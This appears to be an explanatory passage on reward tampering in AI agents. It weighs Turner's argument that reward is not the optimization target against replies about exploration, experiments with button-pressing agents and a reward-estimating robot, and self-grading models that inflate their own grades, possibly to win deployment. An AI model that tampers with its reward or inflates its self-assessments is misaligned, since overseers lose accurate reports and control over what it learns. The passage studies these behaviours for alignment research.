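In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training need not produce an agent whose goal is reward, although many warnings about tampering assume that it does. During training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action. An agent that has only received reward by using the heater becomes more inclined to use the heater. It may never represent reward, and it won't pick up the lamp just because doing so would bring more reward. Similarly, many people avoid drugs that they know would give them intense pleasure, because of what they care about now.

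One reply is that agents explore. Once an agent has tried the lamp, the larger reward also strengthens the habit of using it, even if the agent has no concept of reward. A more capable agent might also work out where its reward comes from and test the idea deliberately, as Cohen and colleagues expect under their assumptions. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether agents will try tampering during training and partly about whether they will come to plan around reward itself.

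The experiments are more relevant to the first point than to the second. Metoyer's agents found the button easily because random behaviour presses it constantly. They ended with less than half of the available reward, so they did not then seek as much as possible. This supports Turner's claim that training by reward need not produce a reward-maximiser, but it is not very reassuring, because the agents still failed at their task. Osei's robot is closer to a reward-seeker by design. Its network estimates the future reward of each action and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, though it can only estimate well for actions it has experienced.

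The self-grading models could have learned either a habit of writing high grades or a plan to get reward. Researchers could test this by telling a trained model that low grades now earn the reward, then checking its next grade before any further training. A model with the habit would give another high grade, while a model pursuing reward would give a low one if it understood and believed the message. Africa and Ting suggest that a model that understood its situation might also inflate its grades even when they earned no reward, for example because good grades make people more likely to deploy it.
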